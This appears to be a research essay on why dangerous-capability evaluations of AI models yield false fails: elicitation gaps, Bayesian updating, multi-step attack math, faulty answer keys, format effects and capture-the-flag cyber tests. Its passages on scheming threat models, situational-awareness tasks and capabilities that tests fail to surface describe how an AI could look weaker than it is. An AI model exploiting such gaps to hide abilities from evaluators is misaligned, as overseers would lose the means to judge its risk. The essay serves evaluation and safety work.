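These accidents refute Google DeepMind's headline claim as worded, because it covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. They do not refute the intended argument, which was about scheming. They also show how easily people overlook a route to harm when they have a particular kind of threat in mind.

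The testers' own methods can also hide a route. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that could solve hard physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. To bring out its full ability and prevent false fails, the testers fine-tune it on derivations. This makes the model less likely to try a simulation. If simulation was its real strength, it will do worse after the training than it could have done before, and the training will have caused a false fail.

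**A person or a tool supplies P.** A model that cannot open a Mechanical Turk account, one of Clymer and colleagues' precursor tasks, could ask its user to open one. Misuse always involves a human, so the assessor has to ask what neither the attacker nor the system can supply. The same problem arises without a human accomplice. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model with little situational awareness may not need much, because somebody may have put the relevant facts in its prompt, leaked a password, or given it far more access than its job requires.

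**The test measures something other than P.** In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), one team built artificial agents with chosen abilities and gave a second team only their test results. The second team used a statistical model to infer what each agent could do, and described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. One agent it got wrong was built to have object permanence, the understanding that a hidden thing still exists, but only in tasks with cups. The agent passed just 10% of the other tasks. The statistical model didn't account for the type of task, so those failures counted as evidence that the agent lacked object permanence altogether. An agent with a narrow version of an ability can still do harm if the harm requires only that version.

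Google DeepMind's tests of situational awareness raise a similar doubt. In nine of the eleven tasks, the model had to realise that it could not finish its job without editing a configuration file. A model that understands its situation well might still miss this because it gives up early or handles tools badly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore assessed how well the same results supported two different claims. They found "moderate" support for the claim that the model did not reliably behave in the ways the tasks tested for. They found only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked the awareness that would matter in real use, which is the claim that must be supported to show inability. Answer formats can cause a similar problem when a task tests whether the model can handle the format.

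**A model can fail a task it is able to do.** *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model that refuses a task has not tried. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity test because of refusals, in which some models abruptly ended the test and others stopped engaging with the task. The same paper reports that errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many tests of AI agents. Some of these errors show a real weakness in using tools. But where the cause is a mismatch between the model and the testers' software, an attacker with better software would not have the same problem.

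Some false fails are bad luck. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and never solved 83 of them. Slightly altered versions of the agent then made another eight attempts at each of the 83 and solved seven. The researchers do not attribute these successes to the alterations. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time (0.9^8), so an unchanged agent would also be expected to solve a few more tasks on later attempts. Eight failures therefore don't show that an attacker who can make a thousand attempts would fail.

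### How far a failure should move the estimate

All four breaks raise the chance that a system with the dangerous capability fails the test anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much this matters. Suppose that before testing, assessors think a system has a 30% chance of being capable, and that an incapable system fails the test 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are capable and 700 are not, and 630 of the incapable ones fail.

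If capable systems fail only 5% of the time, 15 of the 300 fail as well. That makes 645 failures in total, so a system that has failed has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If capable systems fail 40% of the time, 120 of the 750 failures come from them, and the chance is 16%, or about one in six. A 2% chance would reassure most people, but the score sheet looks the same in both cases.

A false-fail rate of 40% may sound too high, but it does not take a terrible test to produce one. Say that one capable system in five would manage without P and really cannot do it. Say that of the other four-fifths, a quarter fail because of a refusal, a broken tool or too few attempts. That makes 20% plus a quarter of 80%, which is 40%. (In the strict sense only the latter group are false fails, since the former do lack P, but both make a dangerous system look harmless.)

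The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test:

| Chance of capability before the test | After a failure, if capable systems fail 5% of the time | After a failure, if capable systems fail 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 2% | 16% |
| 70% | 11% | 51% |

The top row roughly describes a model like GPT-4o, for which failing even a bad test left little doubt that it lacked the capability. The bottom row describes a model whose predecessor came close to the threshold. If that model fails the bad test, there is still a 50% chance that it has the capability.

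All of these numbers are invented. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the Google DeepMind case, asking whether each failure was more likely if the model was incapable than if it was capable. They declined to publish figures because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. That seems the right decision for a public verdict. But the conclusion depends mostly on the failure rate among dangerous systems, which assessors usually have to guess because measuring it would require a collection of systems already known to be dangerous.

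Running more tests helps if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. With the poor test above, one failure lowers the probability that the system is capable from 30% to 16%. A failure on a second, independent test of the same quality lowers it to 8%, and a third lowers it to below 4%. But if all the tests run in the same software, and capable systems fail only because they cannot work with it, a capable system that fails one test will fail them all. If the few incapable systems that pass one test also pass all the others, further failures add no information, and the probability is still 16% after ten failed tests. For this reason, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues refused to count Google DeepMind's eleven awareness tasks as eleven pieces of evidence.

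A mistaken premise about necessity has the same effect. If a model can do the whole task without P, failing a hundred excellent tests of P is no better evidence that it can't do the whole than failing one. Gradability bias is dangerous partly because it gives every test the same flaw. When testers choose every task because a program can score it, the tests all leave out whatever a program cannot score, and a long table of failures may provide little more evidence than a single failure.

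### What happens when a system passes the parts?

Passing every part doesn't reliably show ability at the whole either. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a system succeeds at each step 90% of the time. A tester who looked at the steps separately would record 32 strong results. But if the steps are independent and one mistake ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 is 0.9^32, or about 3%.

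If the system can retry each step once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds about 72.5% of the time. The system's skill is the same as before, but one mistake no longer ends the attack. Whether a mistake ends the attack depends on the target and the attacker, and no test of a single step measures it.

Whether the parts fail independently matters just as much. If the system scores 90% on each part because it understands nine networks in ten completely and fails every part on the tenth, it will complete the whole attack 90% of the time, with no retries. The same 32 part scores are therefore compatible with a success rate on the whole attack anywhere from 3% to 90%.

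It is still unclear how real systems behave between these extremes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so a 90% success rate falls to 81% after one doubling, 66% after two and about 3% after five. The model fitted METR's data on software tasks well, but Ord now thinks instead that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that such data cannot settle the matter, because they do not separate changes in the risk of failure during a task from differences between tasks. If some tasks suit an agent and others do not, the long tasks it completes will mostly be ones that suit it, and its failure rate will seem to fall even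 if it is constant within each task. Running the same tasks repeatedly could distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, multiplying average scores from short tasks will tend to underestimate success on long ones.

That error is the dangerous one for an inability claim, and it can occur even when a system fails every step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be concluded from such a record. Its example is a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which two early Gemini models tried a four-stage task. The testers started the models at the beginning of each stage, ten times per stage, and the models failed every time. Google DeepMind calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance that a single complete run would succeed.

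An attacker makes many attempts, however, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many it would take for the risk of at least one complete success to reach 1%. They count each try at a stage as one attempt and work at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the results show that the risk stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, they show this for only ten attempts, because the model has to pass each stage only once rather than pass all four in a row. An intruder who is already inside a network can often stay there while working on the next step, so the smaller number may be more realistic for some cyberattacks.

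Even these figures depend on generous assumptions. The stages must be the only route to the goal, the model must do no better at stages it reaches by itself than at stages the testers set up for it, and no hidden factor can let it do all the stages or none. If there is such a factor, the small chances at each stage no longer multiply into a tiny chance of completing them all. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates from separate stages can be lower than the success rate on the whole task.

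### The defence: the test is easier than the real thing

People who rely on gradable tests can answer much of this well by arguing from difficulty, without having to identify any indispensable skill. A capture-the-flag puzzle is much easier than a real attack. The player knows that a flaw exists, the target is small, the goal is clear, nobody is defending the machine, and the player finds out at once whether an answer is right. These puzzles also resemble the problems on which developers train their models, because training works best where a program can score every attempt. If anything, then, the tests should overstate the system's ability, and a system that cannot find a planted flaw in a practice program will not find an unplanted one in an electricity company's computers.

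Clymer and colleagues use a version of this in their account of inability arguments. They recommend that developers test a model on a series of easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin of safety is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the dangerous task itself. Goemans and colleagues' advice to start with the easiest threats follows the same reasoning. If the easier task is a simplified version of the harder one, with the same goal and the same methods available to the system, the necessity condition is largely met automatically, because anything that would solve the harder task would also solve the easier one.

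There is also evidence that messier tasks are harder for AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports, from a reading of failed runs, that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. METR's 2026 comments to Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest the same. If this pattern is general, scores on tidy tasks will overstate what a system can do in messier real-world conditions, and a failing score is strong evidence of inability.

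An AI system that fails a task people find easy may still succeed at one they find harder, because AI systems do not share the human ranking of difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls AI capabilities "jagged". The leading systems of the time answered expert-level questions in science and mathematics but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A tester who treated counting as a simpler version of mathematics would have wrongly concluded that these systems could not answer the mathematics questions. Claims that one task is easier than another therefore need support from AI systems' results, for example evidence that models which fail the easy version have so far always failed the hard one.

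Real settings are also easier than tests in some respects. Testers limit a system's attempts, while a criminal can spend weeks, ask other people for help, buy what the system cannot produce, and drop a plan that isn't working. Most importantly, a criminal can choose the target, whereas a test gives the system a fixed set of puzzles and averages its score over all of them. A system that could break into one company in a hundred would score 1% on a fair sample of companies and look harmless. But someone who used it against 300 such companies would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one, if the chances are independent.

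So the defence works well when the model fails by a wide margin on a test that gives it about as much time, help and choice as an attacker would have. A model that cannot solve a beginner's puzzle with plenty of attempts and good tools is far from being able to attack a power grid, and the possibility of unusual routes does little to change that. The defence is much weaker for a model that solves most of the puzzles and falls just short of a threshold. It also stops working once models score near the maximum on the tests.

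### Tests that tell us something only when the model fails

Righetti described the same limit in a 2024 article for the blog Planned Obsolescence, but started from models that pass tests. He imagines the head of an AI company asking whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The model does well on a biology exam, but sceptics reply that anyone could have looked up the answers. It then matches doctoral students on questions that resist a web search, but knowing facts is not enough to make a laboratory procedure work. If it learned to diagnose failed procedures, sceptics could say that a novice would not know what to ask or lack the manual skill to follow the advice. Righetti calls this a "weird one-directionality", meaning that a model that fails one of these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

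A test that capable systems pass 95% of the time and incapable ones pass 60% of the time gives stronger evidence when a system fails than when it passes. With the same 30% starting probability that the system is capable, Bayes' rule gives 5% after a failure and only 40% after a pass. A good precursor task should behave this way, because it tests something necessary for the dangerous capability but not sufficient for it. If a model passes every precursor task, assessors have neither a failure to suggest inability nor proof of danger.

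Righetti warned that, if AI company executives were right about the pace of progress, AI systems might match experts on every available test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too thin to justify costly precautions. AI systems did roughly as well on the tests as he feared, at least in biology, but the response was better. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 when their testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The dispute has since shifted from whether AI can help novices to whether it can replace specialists.

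Righetti's solution was to work backwards from a test that would convince people if a model passed it. Half of a group of non-experts would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, access to a garage-style laboratory, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the procedure and buying the equipment. Failure in such a trial would also be stronger evidence of inability than failure on a question set, because participants would have time, help and a choice of methods. The trial would be expensive, however, and whether judged, open-ended tests can support inability claims in practice is a separate question.

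The reassuring half of Righetti's asymmetry, "if it fails, it's probably safe", holds only if the model still fails after a serious attempt to get it to pass, as one of his own footnotes shows. He cites as a relief a test on failed laboratory procedures from the research organisation FutureHouse, in which models did far worse than doctoral-level researchers. But the researchers could use tools and the models could not. With web search, or some training on similar questions, the models might have done much better.

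Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can tell when the attempt has been serious enough. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper one, because a failure may mean only that the elicitation was too weak, and there is no principled way to check. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a set of cybersecurity tests. Google researchers then gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. A safety case that relied on the 5% figure would have been wrong about what the model could do on the test itself, whatever it could do in real attacks.

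They also argue that because language models can learn from material in the prompt, a system that narrowly fails every component task might pick up what it lacks while working, from instructions or examples that somebody supplies. All of those narrow failures could then disappear at once. This is another form of shared flaw, and it explains why near misses on ten tests should worry an assessor more than ten results recorded as "failed" would suggest.

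The claim that tests cannot set upper bounds is too strong if taken literally. Clymer and colleagues are surely right that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and we know its limits largely from watching it fail. More elicitation effort also does not always produce a large improvement like GPT-4 Turbo's. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss specifically for cyberattack, and it made little difference. A failure under strong elicitation lowers the probability that a system is capable, but not to zero, and near a threshold it may not lower it enough.

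Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. Evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could get the system to do, so it is enough for them to be better than the attacker at bringing out its abilities. They may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. They could probably outdo an amateur, but it is much less clear that they could outdo a state's intelligence service, since nobody outside knows how good such a service is. The advantage also disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, because the attacker can then do everything the evaluators did and has longer to do it. The exception does not cover a system that acts on its own, as in the Google DeepMind case, because the evaluators would have to be better at bringing out the system's abilities than the system is at using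 them.

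## How do answer keys and fixed formats distort scores?

An answer key is a list of the answers a program will accept. Scoring against a key can give a model credit for something it does not know (a false pass) or mark it wrong on something it does know (a false fail). Only false fails directly undermine an inability claim. False passes may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but a model that scores badly despite false passes is, if anything, weaker than its score suggests.

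### Guessing, elimination and memory

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. It gets a quarter of the remaining 60% right, which adds 15 points, so it scores 55%. An assessor can correct for this by subtracting the 25% that pure guessing would earn and dividing by the remaining 75%, which gives 40% again. But the correction assumes that the model guesses evenly among all four options. If it can rule out two wrong options on every question it doesn't know, it scores 70%, and the corrected figure is 60%, which is 20 points too high.

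A model may be able to rule out options without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a public four-option test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. They therefore dropped every question that three language models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick answers without seeing the questions in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. It scored 39% on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. Without that training, the model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so the 41% shows how much the options give away, not how much a typical model exploits.

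Some of this success is legitimate, because working out a missing question from its options can take some knowledge. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), a model that sees the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can may work out that the question is about recycling. Filtering out guessable questions protects only against the models used for the filter. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), 400 legal questions had passed such a filter, yet Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 scored 18 points apart when given only the options.

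Weak models gain the most from eliminating wrong options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options from five questions about the same passage into one list of twenty, so a model had to distinguish each answer from plausible answers to the other questions. On a reading-comprehension test, the strongest of eleven models lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24.

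A model can also pass by repeating an answer it saw during training. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much AI helps novices with biology, reports that a few participants came across some of the test questions posted in full online, where developers' data collection could find them too. One check is to change the numbers in a problem so that a remembered answer is wrong. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with textbook problems in atmospheric science in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They found no significant drop in any model's score, but they don't take this as proof that familiarity gives no advantage.

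### When the key is wrong

One MMLU question asks which of four options is a biotic factor, meaning a living part of the environment, that could affect a population's growth. The key gives the answer as the destruction of the ozone layer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the right answer is a sudden reduction in animal food, so a model that answers correctly loses the mark. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU's key, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics.

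Harder tests tend to have worse keys, because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in many fields. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the answers in those two subjects were incorrect or misleading. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question, and nobody had required a full accuracy check. Scale AI, which helped to create the test, later put the rate at 18%. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole set. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Despite the many flawed questions, eight models gained only 7 to 10 points on average from the revision, though they gained 30 to 40 on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

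For an inability claim, the most useful figure is the share of a model's recorded failures that don't reflect a mistake by the model. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring it. Physicists reviewed the 250 questions from four physics tests on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The question or answer key was faulty in 143 cases, the scoring software had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in only 12. So 95% of the failures were no evidence of a limit on the model's physics ability. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47% to 79% after the audit, though this overstates the effect of better scoring, because the auditors also removed 86 of the 202 questions.

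The share of failures that are false rises as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on one question in ten, and correct answers to those questions are always marked wrong. A model that knows 20% of the answers fails 82 questions in a hundred, and only two of those failures are false. A model that knows 95% fails 14.5 in a hundred, and 9.5 of those, about two-thirds, are false. An assessor can therefore ignore a mediocre key when testing a model like GPT-4o, but not when testing one close to a threshold. Even a perfect model would score only 90% with this key, so it would stay below any higher threshold.

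Efforts to prevent false passes can create false fails. MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong options written by a language model, partly to make guessing harder. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that some of these options are defensible answers. One of the faulty items was a virology question, and a later benchmark copied its wrong answer key.

### Right answers that the scorer rejects

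A correct key can still be incomplete if it omits equivalent forms of the answer. In a question about the tension in a rope, the key had √6·P/18 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the software gave no credit because it compared how the expressions were written. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that the same model scored 32% on 70 challenges from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions, so they derived their own for 56 of the challenges. The model scored 83% on those with their original wording. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the answers were evaluated.

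Strict output formats cause false fails when the format is harder for the model than the subject. Ran and colleagues required each answer to come from a working Python program. Two language models specialised in climate science scored between 0.8% and 3.1% under this rule, and did better when they could answer in prose. Their low scores came partly from poor programming, which would not matter to someone who only wanted an explanation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a similar fault in agent tasks, where the instructions omit a file path that the grading software requires.

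A program can sometimes grade answers without an answer key. Primers, the short pieces of DNA that start the copying of a gene, can have many valid designs. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses software that simulates the copying reaction with the model's primers and checks the result. Chandak and colleagues recommend having a second language model decide whether a free-form answer means the same as the reference answer. On mathematics problems, the second model's judgements agreed almost perfectly with exact checking. This method accepts the reference answer in different words, but it would still reject a valid answer that differs in meaning from the reference.

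Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero on a long virology task. That is reasonable when studying what a product gives its users, but a refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the ability. If a model refuses 30 questions out of 100 and gets 56 of the other 70 right, its score is 56% over all questions and 80% over those it attempted. Neither figure is a reliable measure of ability, since the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. The tester needs a version of the model that will attempt the refused questions.

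### All-or-nothing scoring

In a multiple-response question, the model selects the true statements from a list and gets credit only if the whole selection is correct. A model that is right about 80% of individual statements, with independent mistakes, gets only 33% of five-statement questions fully right (0.8^5) and 11% of ten-statement questions. The best model that Eltahir and colleagues tested answered 88.7% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, correctly, but got all five right in only 55.4% of groups of five questions, close to the 54.9% expected if its mistakes were independent.

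The format nearly eliminates lucky guesses, since random marking gets all five statements right only 3% of the time. Whether it causes false fails depends on how much a partial mistake would matter in the real task. If one wrong instruction ruins the work and nobody can tell which it was, the strict score is the relevant one. If the user can notice the mistake and try again, a mostly correct answer is useful, but the strict score counts it as a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many statements would have to be added or removed to make each answer correct.

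Strict scoring also makes steady progress look sudden. If the model improves from 80% to 90% on individual statements, its score on five-statement questions jumps from 33% to 59%. A developer who relied on the lower figure would greatly overestimate their safety margin.

### The same questions with and without options

The cleanest way to measure a format's effect is to give the same models the same questions in two formats. Ran and colleagues did this with 670 atmospheric-science problems. The models had to answer once by choosing from four options and once by computing the answer to within 5%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) did the same with 150 questions on one day's news in April 2026.

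| Questions | System | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 atmospheric-science problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| The same 670 | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 43.3% |
| The same 670 | GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% |
| 150 news questions | Six chatbots, combined | 86.9% | 70–71% |

Models scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the problems than on the version where they had to compute an answer, partly because the first produced false passes and partly because the second produced false fails. After correcting for guessing and accepting any computed answer within 20% of the key, Ran and colleagues still found gaps of 20 to 39 points across six models. They then found faulty keys in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Removing those templates raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points and the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, leaving gaps of 12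 to 27. The models' written answers show that they often calculated a value that was not on the list and then chose the nearest option. This earned them credit despite their own mistakes, and it could also earn credit for a correct calculation when the key was wrong, so faulty keys lowered the multiple-choice scores less.

Chandak and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-form questions on hard mathematics problems, using exact checking of free-form answers as the standard. About 85% of the errors in the multiple-choice scores were false passes. If the answer key is sound, a low multiple-choice score is therefore better evidence of inability than an equally low score on open questions, where good answers can be marked wrong in more ways. However, multiple-choice tests saturate sooner.

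The six news chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, while Chandak and colleagues found that some models changed rank. Changes in rank matter a lot to people choosing a model, but less for an inability claim, which depends on whether one model's score is below a fixed threshold. Laurent and colleagues report that scores on LABBench2 are 26 to 46 points lower than on the original LAB-Bench, whose multiple-choice format they call a concession to easier grading. Most of LABBench2's questions are new and its settings are more realistic, so the drop does not measure the effect of the format alone.

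### How the AI Security Institute scores open answers

The UK's AI Security Institute came to rely more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice, because open-ended questions resemble what people ask chatbots and give a model no options to eliminate. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen described the method before mid-February 2025 in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. Answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. A language model grades them as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using written guidance for each question. The partially correct grade shows when a model is getting close to a correct answer.

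Much of Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's advice helps to prevent false fails. If the grading guidance demands two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two. If the question asks only for the prime minister's name, the guidance should not mention the election date, because the grader may then mark down an answer that gives just the name. The institute usually has people or AI systems answer the draft questions, then revises questions and guidance together, over two or three rounds. Refusals get their own grade, so testers can count them separately from wrong answers. Each model typically answers every question five times, and the institute averages the grades. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen add that the best of several answers may be more informative for some threats, presumably those where an attacker can ask repeatedly and recognise a good reply.

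The institute also checks the automatic grader. For each new system, experts typically mark 50 answers from each question set, and the testers compare those marks with the grader's. A grader that marks a weak model's answers accurately may misjudge a stronger model's. On finished question sets, agreement was usually between 0.75 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

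Even so, the method has something like an answer key. The grader's instructions describe the guidance as exhaustive, forbid outside information, and say to mark an answer incorrect if it contains none of the listed points. This prevents a lenient grader from inventing reasons to give credit, but it also fails correct approaches that the experts did not foresee. A strong model is more likely than a weak one to come up with such an approach. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say the institute would always combine question sets with other methods, such as longer tasks or controlled trials.

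### What a key cannot hold

An answer key can include only the answers its writers thought of before the test. A plan for a long project has too many acceptable versions to list, and its quality depends on the money, skills and equipment of whoever will carry it out. Software can check some plans without an answer key. In LABBench2's cloning tasks, the model designs a complete procedure for assembling a piece of DNA and writes it in a simple formal language, and a program simulates the steps. The simulation can confirm that the design would produce the right DNA, but not that a given person could make it work in a given laboratory.

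Automatic scoring can test whether a model adapts a method to its setting only when the question describes that setting. In some of the problems Ran and colleagues used, the conditions rule out the textbook method, but even strong models often used it anyway, sometimes against explicit instructions. The scoring program detected this because someone had already worked out the right answer for those conditions. On a real project, someone must first discover that the usual method does not apply.

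Testing whether a model will notice a problem that nobody has asked about is even harder, because the question usually reveals the problem. For LABBench2's troubleshooting tasks, experts planted an error in a laboratory procedure, described the bad result and asked the model to find the cause. In another set of questions, the model is told that experts rejected a study as evidence and must give their reason. These questions test diagnosis, but they don't show whether the model would have warned a user who suspected nothing.

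The multiple-choice format itself suggests that one of the options is right. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers to two questions in every group of five and told the models that they could answer "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an option for 87% to 100% of the questions that no longer had a correct one. When "none of these" appeared as an option under each question, every model made this mistake less often. The models had little or no time to reason before answering, so they might do better in normal use.

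Answer keys measure recall better than planning or adaptation. A model that plans well but forgets facts may therefore be more helpful than its score suggests, since its user can look the facts up.

### Thresholds taken from human scores

Developers often base a model's threshold on people's scores on the same test, as Anthropic does with the Virology Capabilities Test. Distortions that affect people and models alike largely cancel out in this comparison. If the answer key is wrong, a virologist who knows the right answer loses a mark, and so does a model. All-or-nothing scoring keeps the test-takers in the same order but exaggerates the gaps between them. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, the expert virologists' average of 22% would mean they got about 74% of the statements right, and Claude Mythos 5.1's 58% would mean it got about 90% right.

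Short time limits and poor incentives can both lower human scores, and therefore any threshold based on them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and help from colleagues. With a whole day, they would probably have scored higher. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen paid people per answer, with a bonus for correct ones, and found that some responded to hard questions by typing a short wrong answer and moving on. A threshold that is too low for these reasons leads to false passes, so the error is on the cautious side.

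Other differences in testing are less safe because they can make a model look less able than it is. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the model's 52% on a virology test with an expert figure of 21.1%, but the experts answered subsets tailored to them, while the model answered the whole set. The experts would probably have scored lower on the whole set, which includes questions outside their specialities. Beam scored well above the expert figure, but a model that was level with the experts could fall below it and be judged less able. Withholding tools has a similar effect. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested scored below the human experts on LAB-Bench, except on a set of questions about scientific papers, where a tool for searching the papers raised scores dramatically.

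The developer also has to decide which human score to use. In its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) gave two for one multiple-choice biology test, 57% for the median expert and 80% for the experts' consensus. Every model scored above the median expert, but none scored above the consensus. The right standard depends on whether an attacker without AI could consult one expert or several. A developer that chooses the standard after seeing the models' scores can decide whether they count as expert-level.

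## What do capture-the-flag results show about the ability to carry out a cyberattack?

Capture-the-flag challenges avoid most of the problems with answer keys. The player gets a short description of the target, access to it and ordinary security tools, and should be able to read the flag, a random string, only by exploiting the planted weakness. Any method that produces the flag counts, so the designer doesn't have to list the acceptable ones, and the string is too long to guess.

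An AI model plays by issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command, until it submits the flag or uses up its budget. Testers rate each challenge by the experience a person would need to solve it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses four levels. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described a 70-task version of the institute's collection: 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for those with one to three years in security, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten.

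No model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. A developer cannot use a score that high to claim that a model is unable to carry out a cyberattack, so these challenges can now support such claims only for weaker models. Whether failure supports the claim even for those models depends on how solving these challenges differs from carrying out a real attack.

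### What the puzzle leaves out

The designer of a capture-the-flag puzzle chooses the target and puts a flaw in it. A real attacker has to decide which organisation to attack and which of its machines are worth the effort, and may find no usable flaw in any of them.

A real attack also has many steps. AISI points out that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, while attackers chain dozens of steps across several machines over hours, days or weeks. They have to recognise when something found on one machine will give them access to another. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a set of tests modelled on real incidents, adds that short tasks leave no time for errors to build up. In a long attack, a model may act on a false belief about which machines it controls, or spend hours on a route that leads nowhere, and must then notice and recover. Most puzzles also have nobody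 watching for intruders, so a clumsy attempt carries no penalty.

These differences mostly make an attack harder than a puzzle, so a clear failure on the puzzles supports an inability claim. Irregular observes that models often do well on separate tasks and then fail to combine them. If so, scores on the separate tasks overestimate what the models can do, yet Irregular concludes that such tests underestimate the risk.

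Puzzle scores can still underestimate the risk, because attackers can choose easy targets and avoid tasks that require the skills the puzzles test. AISI's tasks include cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but an intruder with a stolen password may not need either skill.

### Does a captured flag mean the model broke in?

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four public collections. The models recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of these, the record showed a successful attack on the target. For another 10.9%, there was no observable attack, but human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out the flag by reasoning. The other 16.2% had neither an observable attack nor confirmed reasoning behind them. In most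 of those cases (151), the flag was exposed somewhere the model could read it. The model had remembered the answer or looked it up in only 17.

Two language models sorted the records, and security researchers checked a sample of 92. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had been demonstrated. The share of unsupported flags was 8.6% in the best collection and 31.0% in Cybench. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an observed attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, and the ranking of the models changed.

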